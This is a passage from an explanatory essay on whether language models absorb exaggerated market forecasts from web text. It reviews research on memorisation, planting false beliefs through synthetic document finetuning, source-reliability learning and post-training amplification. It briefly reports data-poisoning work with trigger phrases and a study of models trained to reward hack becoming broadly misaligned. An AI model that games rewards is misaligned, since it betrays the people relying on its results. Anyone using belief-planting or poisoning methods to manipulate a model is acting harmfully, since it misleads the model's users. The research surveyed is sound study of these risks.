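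The effect on existing models is smaller than the 2026 figures suggest. Extrapolating back from August 2026 at 8.1 points a year puts the share of pages containing machine text at about 11% in January 2025, just after Olmo 3's last snapshot. Most of Olmo 3's 104 snapshots came from years when there was hardly any machine text. Models trained on 2026 crawls are more exposed to it.

### Counting the forecasts

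Nobody appears to have counted the forecast sentences in a training set, but a rough guess is possible for Olmo 3, whose final mix contained about 4.5 trillion tokens of web text. If 0.6% of that were organizational news, the same share as in Wettig and colleagues' text after filtering with DCLM-fasttext, it would come to 27 billion tokens, or about 27 million items of 1,000 tokens each. If one in a thousand of those items contained a market forecast, there would be 27,000 items with forecasts. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and the total could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

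The effect of 27,000 items depends on their share of the text on the same subject. Millions of pages discuss the future of AI, so a few hundred press releases might be a negligible share. But press releases may be nearly all the text about the 2030 market for connected pet feeders. The second premise is therefore most plausible for obscure markets, where few people would notice a wrong answer.

An index of n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens, would replace the guess with a count. To build one common kind of index, a program sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side. To count them, the program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 43 steps each for Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens.

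Dodge and colleagues showed that this sort of search is practical on C4. They put a searchable version of C4 online and looked for test questions from popular benchmarks, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. For one set of news summaries, 15.5% of the reference answers appeared in C4 word for word. Wettig and colleagues cite a later tool, by Elazar and colleagues, for searching much larger collections.

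A figure as exact as Grand View Research's 1,811.75 billion would be easy to find because nearly every match would be a copy of it, although a search would miss copies rounded to 1.8 trillion. "50 billion" is harder to find because it also occurs in sentences about dollars, stars and barrels of oil. A search for it would have to require "devices" or "things" and "2020" within a few dozen words, and also match "50bn" and "fifty billion".

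Someone would then have to read a sample of the matches, or train a classifier to do it. IEEE Spectrum's article has the forecast in its title but argues that the forecast is out of date, so counting matches alone would include a rebuttal as another repetition. Each match needs a label for whether the page endorses the forecast, disputes it or reports what happened. The page's format, its publisher and the number of times the page appears in the training mix should also be recorded. For the 50 billion forecast, the most informative result would be the ratio of pages that endorse it to pages that give a count for 2020.

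## How repeated claims in training text become a model's answers

After training on many copies of "50 billion devices by 2020", a model might recite the figure when asked for it. It might also use the figure in other reasoning, such as estimating how many antennas the world would need, or stick to it when a user objects. Even an exact count of the forecasts in the training set would not show which of these the model does. The third premise, that training turns repeated claims into answers, matters most if models do more than recite, because a figure that a model can only recite would distort few of its other estimates.

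### Reciting a figure and using it

Models can recite some past economic figures almost exactly. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for such figures by name and date, with no other context. For dates before the model's knowledge cutoff of October 2023, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the US unemployment rate and 0.15 points for GDP growth. For later dates, the average errors were 0.26 and 0.95 points. Recall was strongest for recent years, probably because recent figures appear more often in the training text.

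For GDP, they asked for the earliest published estimate, which statisticians later revise. The small error suggests that a model can store a first estimate separately from later revisions. If so, it could also store a forecast separately from its outcome, and the number of pages stating each figure would not be enough to predict which one it gives.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues then told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and judge whether GDP growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for quarters between 2010 and its actual training cutoff, and only 40% for quarters after that cutoff. This rules out testing the inheritance claim by asking a current model to forecast 2020 as if it were 2012. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a good answer might be recall, and a bad one might imitate what people expected at the time. A model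 that answers "50 billion" may be repeating a forecast it knows people made.

A model that can recite a fact may not be able to use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models invented facts by finetuning them, or training them further on a small set of text. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models saw the same statement repeated in two fixed formats, while others saw 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The models then had to answer new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

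A lenient grader accepted any answer that contained the fact, while a strict grader required the right conclusion. After training on repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 points higher with the lenient grader because they often stated the fact without drawing the conclusion. The gap was 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. Repeating the same statement for longer kept recall high but did not consistently improve how well the models used the fact.

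These results give deduplication an awkward side effect. The word-for-word copies it removes mostly teach recitation, while the reworded versions that survive are the kind that teach a model to use the number. (This is an inference, since O'Neill and colleagues did not study web pages.)

They also found that a model can stop giving a fact without losing all trace of it. After training on twenty facts in sequence, models taught with repeated statements answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% for those taught with varied examples. But when a model taught with repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it usually still gave the statement a higher probability than before training, and kept a median of 69% of the original increase. A test for inherited forecasts should therefore measure the probability a model gives to a vendor's figure and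 also check whether the figure appears in its answers.

### Planting false claims in a model

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to find out whether developers could change what a model believes, which might be useful for AI safety. Their experiment is also one of the most detailed tests of how false claims in text become a model's answers. They planted 24 false claims in four classes:

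| Class | Example of a planted claim | Relation to what the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No training text contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts some training text, but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but fails on inspection |
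| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They used a language model to turn each description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4 and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the text, usually planting one claim per model. For comparison, they tried a persuasive prompt and a method called mechanistic editing, which changes the specific weights that link a subject to an attribute.

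One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of the usual 350 °F (177 °C). Slocum and colleagues then gave the models tasks that depended on the temperature without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven. Other tasks were Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations that multiply several guesses together. One was to estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance budgets, which depend on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Except for some egregious claims, the finetuned models generally gave answers that fitted the false claim, while mechanistic editing mostly failed to produce such answers.

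A published transcript for a different claim shows how far the effect might reach, and why single examples are hard to interpret. The planted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The question was how much tuition graduate programs combining psychology and quantitative finance bring in each year in the northeastern United States. The finetuned model estimated $66 million, and the mechanistically edited model, which didn't use the claim, estimated about $23 million. The planted description gave no tuition or enrollment figures, so the claim appears to have nearly tripled the estimate. However, a model that received the claim in its prompt also used it and also arrived at $23 million. The higher figure may owe as much to chance as to the claim. (The finetuned model gave its total as $66,004,564, a precision that a market-research firm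 might envy.)

### Holding to a claim under challenge

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in several ways. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Claims planted by finetuning mostly survived, while claims planted by a prompt often did not. In one transcript, the finetuned model kept saying that Kansas voters had narrowly approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, although they had rejected it. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "indeed problematic".

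*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar result with a quarter of the documents. Its comparison used 25 models, each finetuned on 10,000 documents about one claim. These models stuck to their claims better under repeated objections than models trained to accept any facts in their prompt.

More reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in Qwen3-32B and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F, but it still settled on 450 °F. Models switched positions while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, agreement with the false claims stayed level or rose with size.

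Agreement with the planted claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. An assistant with search might therefore drop a forecast it learned in training if it found a reliable count. But false search results also swayed the original model, so search could introduce a new error.

Figures that appear very often in the training text may be harder to correct through the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a prompt gave models a false fact, such as that London is the capital of Poland. The more often the subject appeared in the training text, the more likely the models were to ignore the prompt and give the memorised answer. The paper adds that this effect varies between models and can change considerably with the wording of the question. If the same is true of forecasts, a user may have more trouble correcting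 a famous forecast than an obscure one.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classed most of the planted claims as true. For a stricter test, they planted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes to find any consistent difference between the two groups. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. The egregious claims were the weakest on most tests. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

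### How many documents, and what kind

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models usually began to agree with a false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, though egregious claims required more documents. For plausible claims, far fewer distinct documents were enough if the researchers repeated them to keep the total amount of training the same. Olmo 3's developers do something similar when they repeat their highest-scoring pages.

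Olmo 3's training mix contains, at a rough guess, 27,000 press releases and similar items with forecasts, spread across all markets. At 2,000 documents per claim, they would be enough for only 13 figures, even if all the items concerned those 13 markets. Few individual figures are therefore likely to reach 2,000 documents through press releases alone. A famous forecast such as 50 billion devices could reach that number if news articles and blogs are included, but nobody appears to have counted the documents that repeat it.

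The variety of the documents mattered as well as their number. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the low end, the documents only paraphrased the original description. Greater variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved performance on the indirect questions. O'Neill and colleagues got most of the benefit from varied recall and paraphrase questions alone, perhaps because their test questions were only a step or two from the fact. Slocum and colleagues' indirect questions were further removed, such as the one connecting oven temperature to a bakery's maintenance budget.

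A forecast on the web gains this kind of variety when people use it. A consultant cites it in a strategy guide, a chipmaker uses it to justify a factory, and a blogger asks what it means for privacy. By analogy with the experiment, a number that people build on should influence a model's other estimates more than one they only copy.

Slocum and colleagues also revised a weak set of documents to see which improvements helped. Stating the claim more directly and making the documents more consistent with the description helped substantially. Making them more realistic helped much less, and changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them had no strong effect. A market-research press release is direct, since it often puts its number in the headline, but it may not be consistent with other pages on the same subject.

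Finally, plausible claims were easier to plant. The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor.

### What the experiments suggest about forecasts

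Slocum and colleagues did not plant any forecasts, so applying their results to forecasts is inference. The closest claims they planted were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training text from 2015 may contain rival forecasts of the number of connected devices in 2020 but not the actual count, and the same is true of text from 2026 and the size of the AI market in 2030. Forecasts of growth also sound plausible in a field that has been growing, which should make them easier for a model to absorb.

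The results for this class are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers chose surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted the claim that they had not happened. The original model rated many of these false claims as more likely than the truth, so its agreement with them was high before any finetuning. It also often refused to answer because the event was after its cutoff, and the scores excluded refusals.

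The original model refused about 50% of the time, and the finetuned models about 20%. Training on confident documents evidently made the models more likely to answer questions about events they would otherwise have treated as unknown. If forecasts have the same effect, a model might give a figure for 2030 too readily. That would contribute to overconfidence even if the forecasts in its training text were too low as often as too high.

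Forecasts are also worded differently from the planted events, which were stated as facts. In a press release, a market "is expected to reach" some size. A model could correctly learn that Grand View Research expects a market of 1,811.75 billion dollars without learning that the market will be that large. An experimenter could test this by planting the same number as a fact in one model and as a firm's expectation in another, then asking both models for their own estimates of the market's size.

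A forecast no longer resembles a claim about events after the cutoff once its date has passed and the outcome enters the training data. A current model was probably trained on both the forecast of 50 billion devices and the later counts, so the forecast is more like a claim about events before the cutoff. Those claims were also fairly easy to plant, but the researchers used thousands of documents that all agreed.

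### From planted documents to the open web

Pages on the web often disagree, and Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what a model learns when its training text does. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability,

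$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n},$$

where $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth. With a consistent false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. So training weakly favoured the truth over scattered errors, but not over consistent ones. (One false rule of a different design was an exception, and the models did somewhat disfavour it.)

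Commercial forecasts could differ widely and still all be wrong in the same direction. The three firms' figures for the AI market in 2030 range from 864 to 1,812 billion dollars, so a model may not settle on any one of them. But if all three firms extrapolate from the same few years of fast growth, their errors will share a direction. If a model learned the three figures with the 50%, 30% and 20% probabilities in the earlier example, its answers would average about 1,480 billion dollars. Averaging cancels errors only when some are too high and others too low, so if the market turned out to be worth 800 billion, below all three forecasts, the average would still be too high.

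The weak preference for the truth that models show in mathematics may also not carry over to market forecasts. A model can learn the rule for multiplication because the answer follows from the numbers in the problem, but it cannot calculate the size of a market in 2030 from anything on a web page in 2025.

The web also dilutes each claim far more than the finetuning experiments did. In the main experiment, half of the documents concerned the planted claim. Five million tokens, the upper end of the range in which belief usually emerged, would be less than a millionth of Olmo 3's final mix. It isn't clear whether the number of documents or their share matters more. Krestnikov cites work on data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful documents in training text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew, which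 suggests that dilution may not offer much protection. But they mostly planted an unusual trigger phrase that no other page contradicted, whereas a market forecast competes with other pages about the same market.

Concentrated training made models bring up the planted subjects when nobody had asked about them, a side effect that ordinary pretraining is less likely to produce. One model that had learned a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned it when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data reduced this, as did starting each planted document with a special marker that the model did not have to predict. Slocum and colleagues used both measures in their main experiments, but the models still brought up the planted subjects somewhat more than the original model did. Their results may therefore overstate how readily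 a model would bring up a forecast from its pretraining data.

*LMEnt* (2025) tracked models' recall of facts during pretraining and found that models recalled frequent facts better, though not reliably. Over intervals of 20,000 training steps, models learned about 8% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in 1 to 10 chunks of text, and forgot about 5% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000. A model may therefore learn a forecast that it rarely sees or forget one that it sees often.

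The order of training also differs. Slocum and colleagues trained their claims into a finished assistant, so no later training could weaken them. A model usually encounters a forecast from the web during pretraining, before post-training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) came closer to this order by adding synthetic documents between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favorably, but they still became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning taught them to do it. The documents were supposed to prevent that misalignment.

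Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can predictably steer later learning when they add a new association, but do not easily override an existing one. This again suggests that press releases have more influence on a model's forecasts for obscure markets, where the model has few existing associations to override.

### How post-training can amplify a majority

Post-training could also exaggerate whichever view is most common. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 sets of training examples, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in five ways. All five began with training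 on example answers, and four then added training on pairs of better and worse answers, reinforcement learning, or both in either order.

All five methods amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of questions from the training set. The average amplification ranged from 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points across combinations of model and survey topic. At the middle of that range, a model trained on a 70–30 mix would give the majority answer about 80% of the time. Adding general training data did not remove the effect. Methods that ended with reinforcement learning amplified the imbalance least.

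The models shifted toward the majority view on questions that the training set did not cover, but usually by less than the imbalance in the training examples. These questions are probably the better comparison for forecasts, because post-training data is unlikely to cover the future size of most markets. The imbalance was in the post-training examples, not web text, so the experiment shows that post-training can amplify a majority in its own examples, but not that it amplifies the most common forecast on the web. The experiment also could not measure what opinions the models had absorbed in pretraining, because the base models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions.

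A model can exaggerate a majority even without post-training if it always gives its most probable answer. If it assigned Grand View's market figure a probability of 50% and the other two 30% and 20%, it would give Grand View's every time. Liu and colleagues ruled this out as the whole explanation for their results, because the amplification remained when they compared the models' full probabilities.

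Letting the models reason before answering brought their answers close to the proportions in the training examples, but in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, reasoning rarely led models to reject a planted claim. These results are compatible because a model can reproduce the mix of views in its training text without correcting it. If most of the forecasts in that text are too high, a model whose answers match their proportions exactly will still give forecasts that are too high on average.

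Liu and colleagues also found that opinions can spread from one model to another even when the training text contains none. They had models with opposite leanings answer general questions, including grade-school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired their teachers' leanings on the survey questions. Nobody appears to have tested whether a tendency to forecast fast growth also spreads this way. If it does, removing every commercial forecast from a model's web text might not prevent the bias, because the model could still pick it up from another model's answers.

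## Whether models learn to discount unreliable sources during training

A model trained on text full of exaggerated forecasts could still give accurate ones if it adjusted each figure for the publisher's past accuracy. The fourth premise of the inheritance claim is that models do not adjust enough. Testing this premise requires knowing how much they should adjust.

### How large a discount should be

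A source discount converts a published forecast into an estimate of the outcome. For each of the source's past forecasts, divide the outcome by the forecast. If the resulting ratios are $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and the new forecast is $F$, then

$$\text{discounted estimate} = F \times \operatorname{median}(r_1, \dots, r_n).$$

In an invented example, ten of a publisher's forecasts have come due, and the ratios of outcome to forecast are 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.38, 0.42, 0.50, 0.65, 0.90 and 1.10. The median ratio is 0.40, so the median estimate for a new forecast of 50 billion devices is 20 billion. The lowest and highest ratios give a range of 7.5 to 55 billion. If the new forecast is of the same kind as the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 gaps below, between and above the ten past ratios. Nine of those gaps lie inside the range, so the outcome has a 9 in 11 chance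 (about 82%) of falling within it.

A reader can use the median ratio to correct a source's directional bias and the spread of the ratios to correct its overconfidence. Some sources need only one of these corrections. If a publisher's forecasts were always exactly 2.5 times the true value, a reader could multiply them by 0.4 and get perfect forecasts. If another publisher's ratios had a median of 1 but ran from 0.1 to 10, its forecasts would need no correction for bias but would be nearly worthless. A model that ignored every biased publisher, instead of adjusting for the bias, would therefore lose useful information.

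The past forecasts also have to resemble the new one. The ten-year forecast of connected devices missed by far more than the five-year one, so a discount based on five-year forecasts would be too small for a ten-year forecast.

### Why a thousand copies are close to one piece of evidence

Suppose a thousand bloggers repeat a forecast of 50 billion devices without checking it. They would have repeated it whether the true number was going to be 20 billion or 50 billion, so their pages don't help a reader decide between the two. In practice, a few bloggers might compare the forecast with sales figures and leave it out if it looked wrong, which makes a thousand pages slightly stronger evidence than one.

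There is a standard formula for how much more. If $n$ estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. A thousand pages with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1 independent estimates. Even firms that do their own calculations may share assumptions about growth, and ten firms with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8.

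Pretraining has no such correction. Every reworded copy that survives deduplication is one more passage for the model to predict. In Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory mathematics solutions, models preferred the answers from a consistent false rule in 72% of comparisons when those answers made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Scattered errors had less influence. When each correct solution appeared alongside four different random errors, it kept 36% of the probability, although a model that only copied frequencies would have given it 20%. Copies of one forecast are more like the consistent rule, because they all agree. (Repetition also matters for text in a prompt, where Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that it could reverse models' preference for more credible sources.)

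### Why predicting text might or might not teach a discount

Training puts some pressure on a model to rely more on reliable sources, because reliable text helps it predict other text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Wikipedia and the anonymous forum 4chan. Absorbing a Wikipedia article on Cleopatra helps a model predict textbooks and quizzes that mention her. A false claim on 4chan is much less useful for predicting other text. Similarly, a model that learned "50 billion devices by 2020" as fact would be worse at predicting pages from 2021 that report 21.7 billion.

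But the model also has to predict 4chan posts and press releases, and it may learn to treat their claims as true in the process.

A deeper problem is that text can help predict other text without being true. If a thousand pages repeat a forecast, learning it helps a model predict all of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues themselves warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could seem well supported because they are so prevalent. Judged by how much it helps predict other text, the most widely copied vendor forecast would look like one of the most reliable.

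Consistent bias may also be harder for training to remove than random error. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, a single digit in each problem determined which of several wrong answers accompanied the correct one. The models gave the correct answer about 43% to 45% of the probability, compared with about 55% to 57% when the wrong answer was random. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved toward the false answers or had become less sure of the correct one. Still, the result suggests that if a publisher always exaggerates its forecasts by the same factor, its errors may be the easiest for a model to learn, even though they are also the easiest for a careful reader to correct. Krestnikov's models could not correct for sources because the text did not indicate who had written each solution.

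### Learning a source's record

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave a model the information that Krestnikov's models lacked. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the finetuning text also included descriptions with no source attached, each matching the description from one of the two sources. The model could treat these unattributed descriptions as outcomes and judge the sources against them.

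The researchers then asked the finetuned model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, about the other 20 chatbots. The model gave TechNews's description 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about every chatbot in the first group, 92% when it had been right 75% of the time, and 60% when the two sources were equally reliable.

Forty resolved cases can be enough for a model to learn which of two sources is more reliable, even when that source is sometimes wrong. But the model only had to recall a description, not act on it. Berglund and colleagues also asked the model to behave as the more reliable source had described, and their early results were inconclusive. Similarly, a model might repeat the more reliable firm's market forecast when asked for it, yet use the other firm's figure in a calculation.

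### Tags that mark reliable and unreliable text

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from the source's later statements. They took 4,000 famous people from a database and replaced most of their names with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". From these they made two kinds of short document:

- **Questions and answers** about an alias, such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".
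- **Definitions** that linked an alias to a name. Each began with a tag, a random string of six characters.

One tag marked definitions that agreed with the questions and answers. The other marked definitions that contradicted them, so if "abc" was defined as Socrates, the answers about "abc" were not true of Socrates. Because the tags were random strings, the model could not have learned anything about them before the experiment.

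In the first stage, the researchers finetuned Pythia, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on both kinds of document, with about 1,000 people for each tag. From this, the model could learn that definitions with the reliable tag helped it predict the answers, while the others did not. In the second stage, they trained it on definitions of new aliases, about 320 for each tag, with no questions or answers, and then tested it on questions about those aliases. They graded its answers as if every new definition were correct, so a model that ignored the tags would have scored about the same on both groups.

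The model did better on aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times, with new aliases, tags and groups of people each time, and describe the difference as small but significant. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the model learned how much to learn from each tag, though the training wasn't designed to teach it that.

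The result is more convincing because the second stage contained no questions, so the model did not reduce its training loss by absorbing one tag's definitions more than the other's. The loss was also almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict the unreliable text about as well as the reliable text, but it used the unreliable text less afterwards. This shows that a model can discount unreliable text even after learning to predict it.

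However, the discount was far from complete. In the first stage, models scored slightly worse on aliases with contradictory definitions than on aliases with no definition. Even after training on many questions that contradicted the definitions tagged as unreliable, they had absorbed some of the content of those definitions.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The model treated the two tags alike when each was right half the time, and the difference in treatment grew as one tag became more reliable and the other less so. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence about each alias. It absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones. If real sources work like the tags, a generally accurate trade magazine that reprints a vendor's forecast could do more harm than the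 vendor's own press release.

Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. This is encouraging for current models, which are much larger. But the experiment requires a model to have learned facts about famous people, and bigger models have learned more of them, so the trend may partly reflect this rather than a better ability to discount unreliable sources.

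The effect depended on word order. It appeared when the name came last in the definition, after the tag and the alias in either order. When the tag came last, the effect disappeared on questions that asked for the name and was weaker on the others. News stories often put the source last too, as in "the market will reach 1.8 trillion dollars by 2030, according to Grand View Research". A model predicts the number in that sentence before it reaches the firm's name, so it might have more trouble linking the number to the firm's record.

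The effect also weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, the number of documents that a model processes before each update to its weights. It almost vanished when a batch contained the whole training set. The models' scores also fell overall, so this result is hard to interpret. Pretraining batches are large but contain only a tiny fraction of the data, and it isn't clear whether the effect depends on a batch's absolute size or its share of the data.

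### A new tag that did better than the reliable one

One result fits poorly with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. In the second stage, the researchers also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one, and it still did worst with the unreliable tag.

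Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag did better than the new tag. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to make less use of the unreliable tag, and something else about that stage may have reduced its use of both familiar tags on this kind of question.

If the result carries over to web text, a model would believe an unfamiliar publisher by default, and might even believe it more than a familiar one with a good record. It would discount only publishers whose failures were well documented, so it would not discount the many market forecasts that come from small firms whose past forecasts nobody has checked.

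### How the discount might work inside the model

One of two possible mechanisms that Krasheninnikov and colleagues investigated involves gradients, the directions in which documents push the model's weights during training. After the first stage, the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with the gradients for the matching questions, so learning such a definition would also help the model answer those questions. The researchers measured this before training the model on these definitions, so it was already prepared to learn more from one tag than the other.

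The other possibility is that the model stores all the definitions but retrieves those with the reliable tag more often. This was tested by training probes to tell from the model's internal activity which tag an alias's definition had carried. The probes failed in the standard word order, so the model probably wasn't checking the tag when it answered, although it might still have retrieved only from where it had stored the reliable definitions.

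If a model discounts unreliable sources during training but keeps no usable record of where its information came from, a prompt to "ignore vendor forecasts" will not help much, because the model may no longer be able to separate what it learned from vendors from what it learned elsewhere.

### Changing the apparent credibility of documents

The tag experiment led Slocum and colleagues to test whether more credible documents were better at planting false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. They had another model, Claude, revise their synthetic documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible:

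| Revision | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Replace invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones | No clear difference |
| Use believable but invented people and institutions | No clear difference |
| Remove all affiliations and signs of credibility | No clear difference |
| Replace technical language with lay terms | Weaker on some measures |

The lay wording had its largest effect on a test in which the model chose between two detailed accounts, one true and one false. Those accounts used technical language, so a model trained on technical documents may have recognized the false one more easily. The lay revisions also changed more of the text than the other revisions did, and often made it more generic. It is therefore unclear whether the model gave less credit to informal writing or learned less from vaguer documents.

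Some independent evidence supports an effect of style. Krestnikov cites *Formality is Favored* (2024) as evidence that models faced with conflicting knowledge follow the more formal and polished version. If so, models may favor commercial forecasts, since a market-research press release is usually more formal than a blog post that disputes it.

### Telling the model that a document is false

Slocum and colleagues also began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. This was a much blunter signal than changing an institution's name. A longer version of the warning also listed the false parts of the document.

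The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. They worked no better when they were more conspicuous, calling the document a fake from "Makebelievistan", or when they were moved into synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant.

The models could interpret the warnings, and they easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, yet it still absorbed their claims in training. A model's ability to recognize an unreliable document when asked therefore does not show that it learns less from that document.

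Only one approach consistently prevented the models from absorbing the claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt, the assistant's standing instructions, told it to pretend the false claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction at the top of a document worked less well. They suggest that the instruction to pretend confined the learning to a role, so the model's ordinary answers did not change.

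The wording of a denial may matter too. LessWrong user gabeorosan reports that, in informal finetuning tests, simply stating that a document was false had little effect. Belief fell significantly when the text named a known fiction author as its writer, or when a credible expert denied the claim. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a model responds better to warnings of a kind it has already seen in ordinary text. If so, an article in which a named analyst disputes a forecast might reduce a model's belief in it more than a standard disclaimer about "forward-looking statements" would.

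In a related side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when they asked it about names, but not when they asked about attributes such as the country where someone had lived. Even a plain negation did not reliably stop the model from using the negated statement.

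### Why the experiments disagree

The main difference between the experiments is probably that training showed how reliable each random tag was, but not how reliable the institutions were. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on around a thousand aliases for each tag, with answers that agreed or disagreed with the definitions. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, and nothing in the finetuning data showed whether the institutions in them were usually right. Each model's documents had also all undergone the same revision, so no model was trained on both credible and less credible sources.

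This can't be the whole explanation, because a model should already have learned something about well-known institutions from pretraining. If pretraining had taught Llama to give famous universities much more weight than unnamed authors, the revisions should have made a difference. They did not, which is evidence against a strong discount based on names. However, the researchers did not test sources with a bad reputation, such as a tabloid known for hoaxes, so Llama might still discount those. The failure of the warnings makes a large discount less likely, though web pages rarely open with an explicit warning.

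Slocum and colleagues could have missed a modest discount because they trained the model on so many documents. They used 40,000 for each claim, at least four times the number at which belief usually began to appear. If documents from a weak source taught the model half as much as others, 40,000 of them would still have the effect of 20,000. The tag experiment could show a smaller difference in learning because each new alias had a single one-line definition, which the model saw ten times. Repeating the credibility test with 2,000 documents would be a better way to look for a discount.

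Position may also explain part of the difference, since the tags were next to the claims they marked, while an institution's name could appear anywhere in a 500-token document. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the warnings came at the top of each document and still failed on plausible claims.

The experiments suggest that a model can learn to discount a source, but only with a clear label and many cases in which other text shows the source to be right or wrong. Otherwise, it seems to accept plausible claims from almost anyone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets and list a test on real training data as future work, and no well-known study has replicated their two-stage experiment at a much larger scale. Slocum and colleagues used a far bigger model but tested a different kind of signal.

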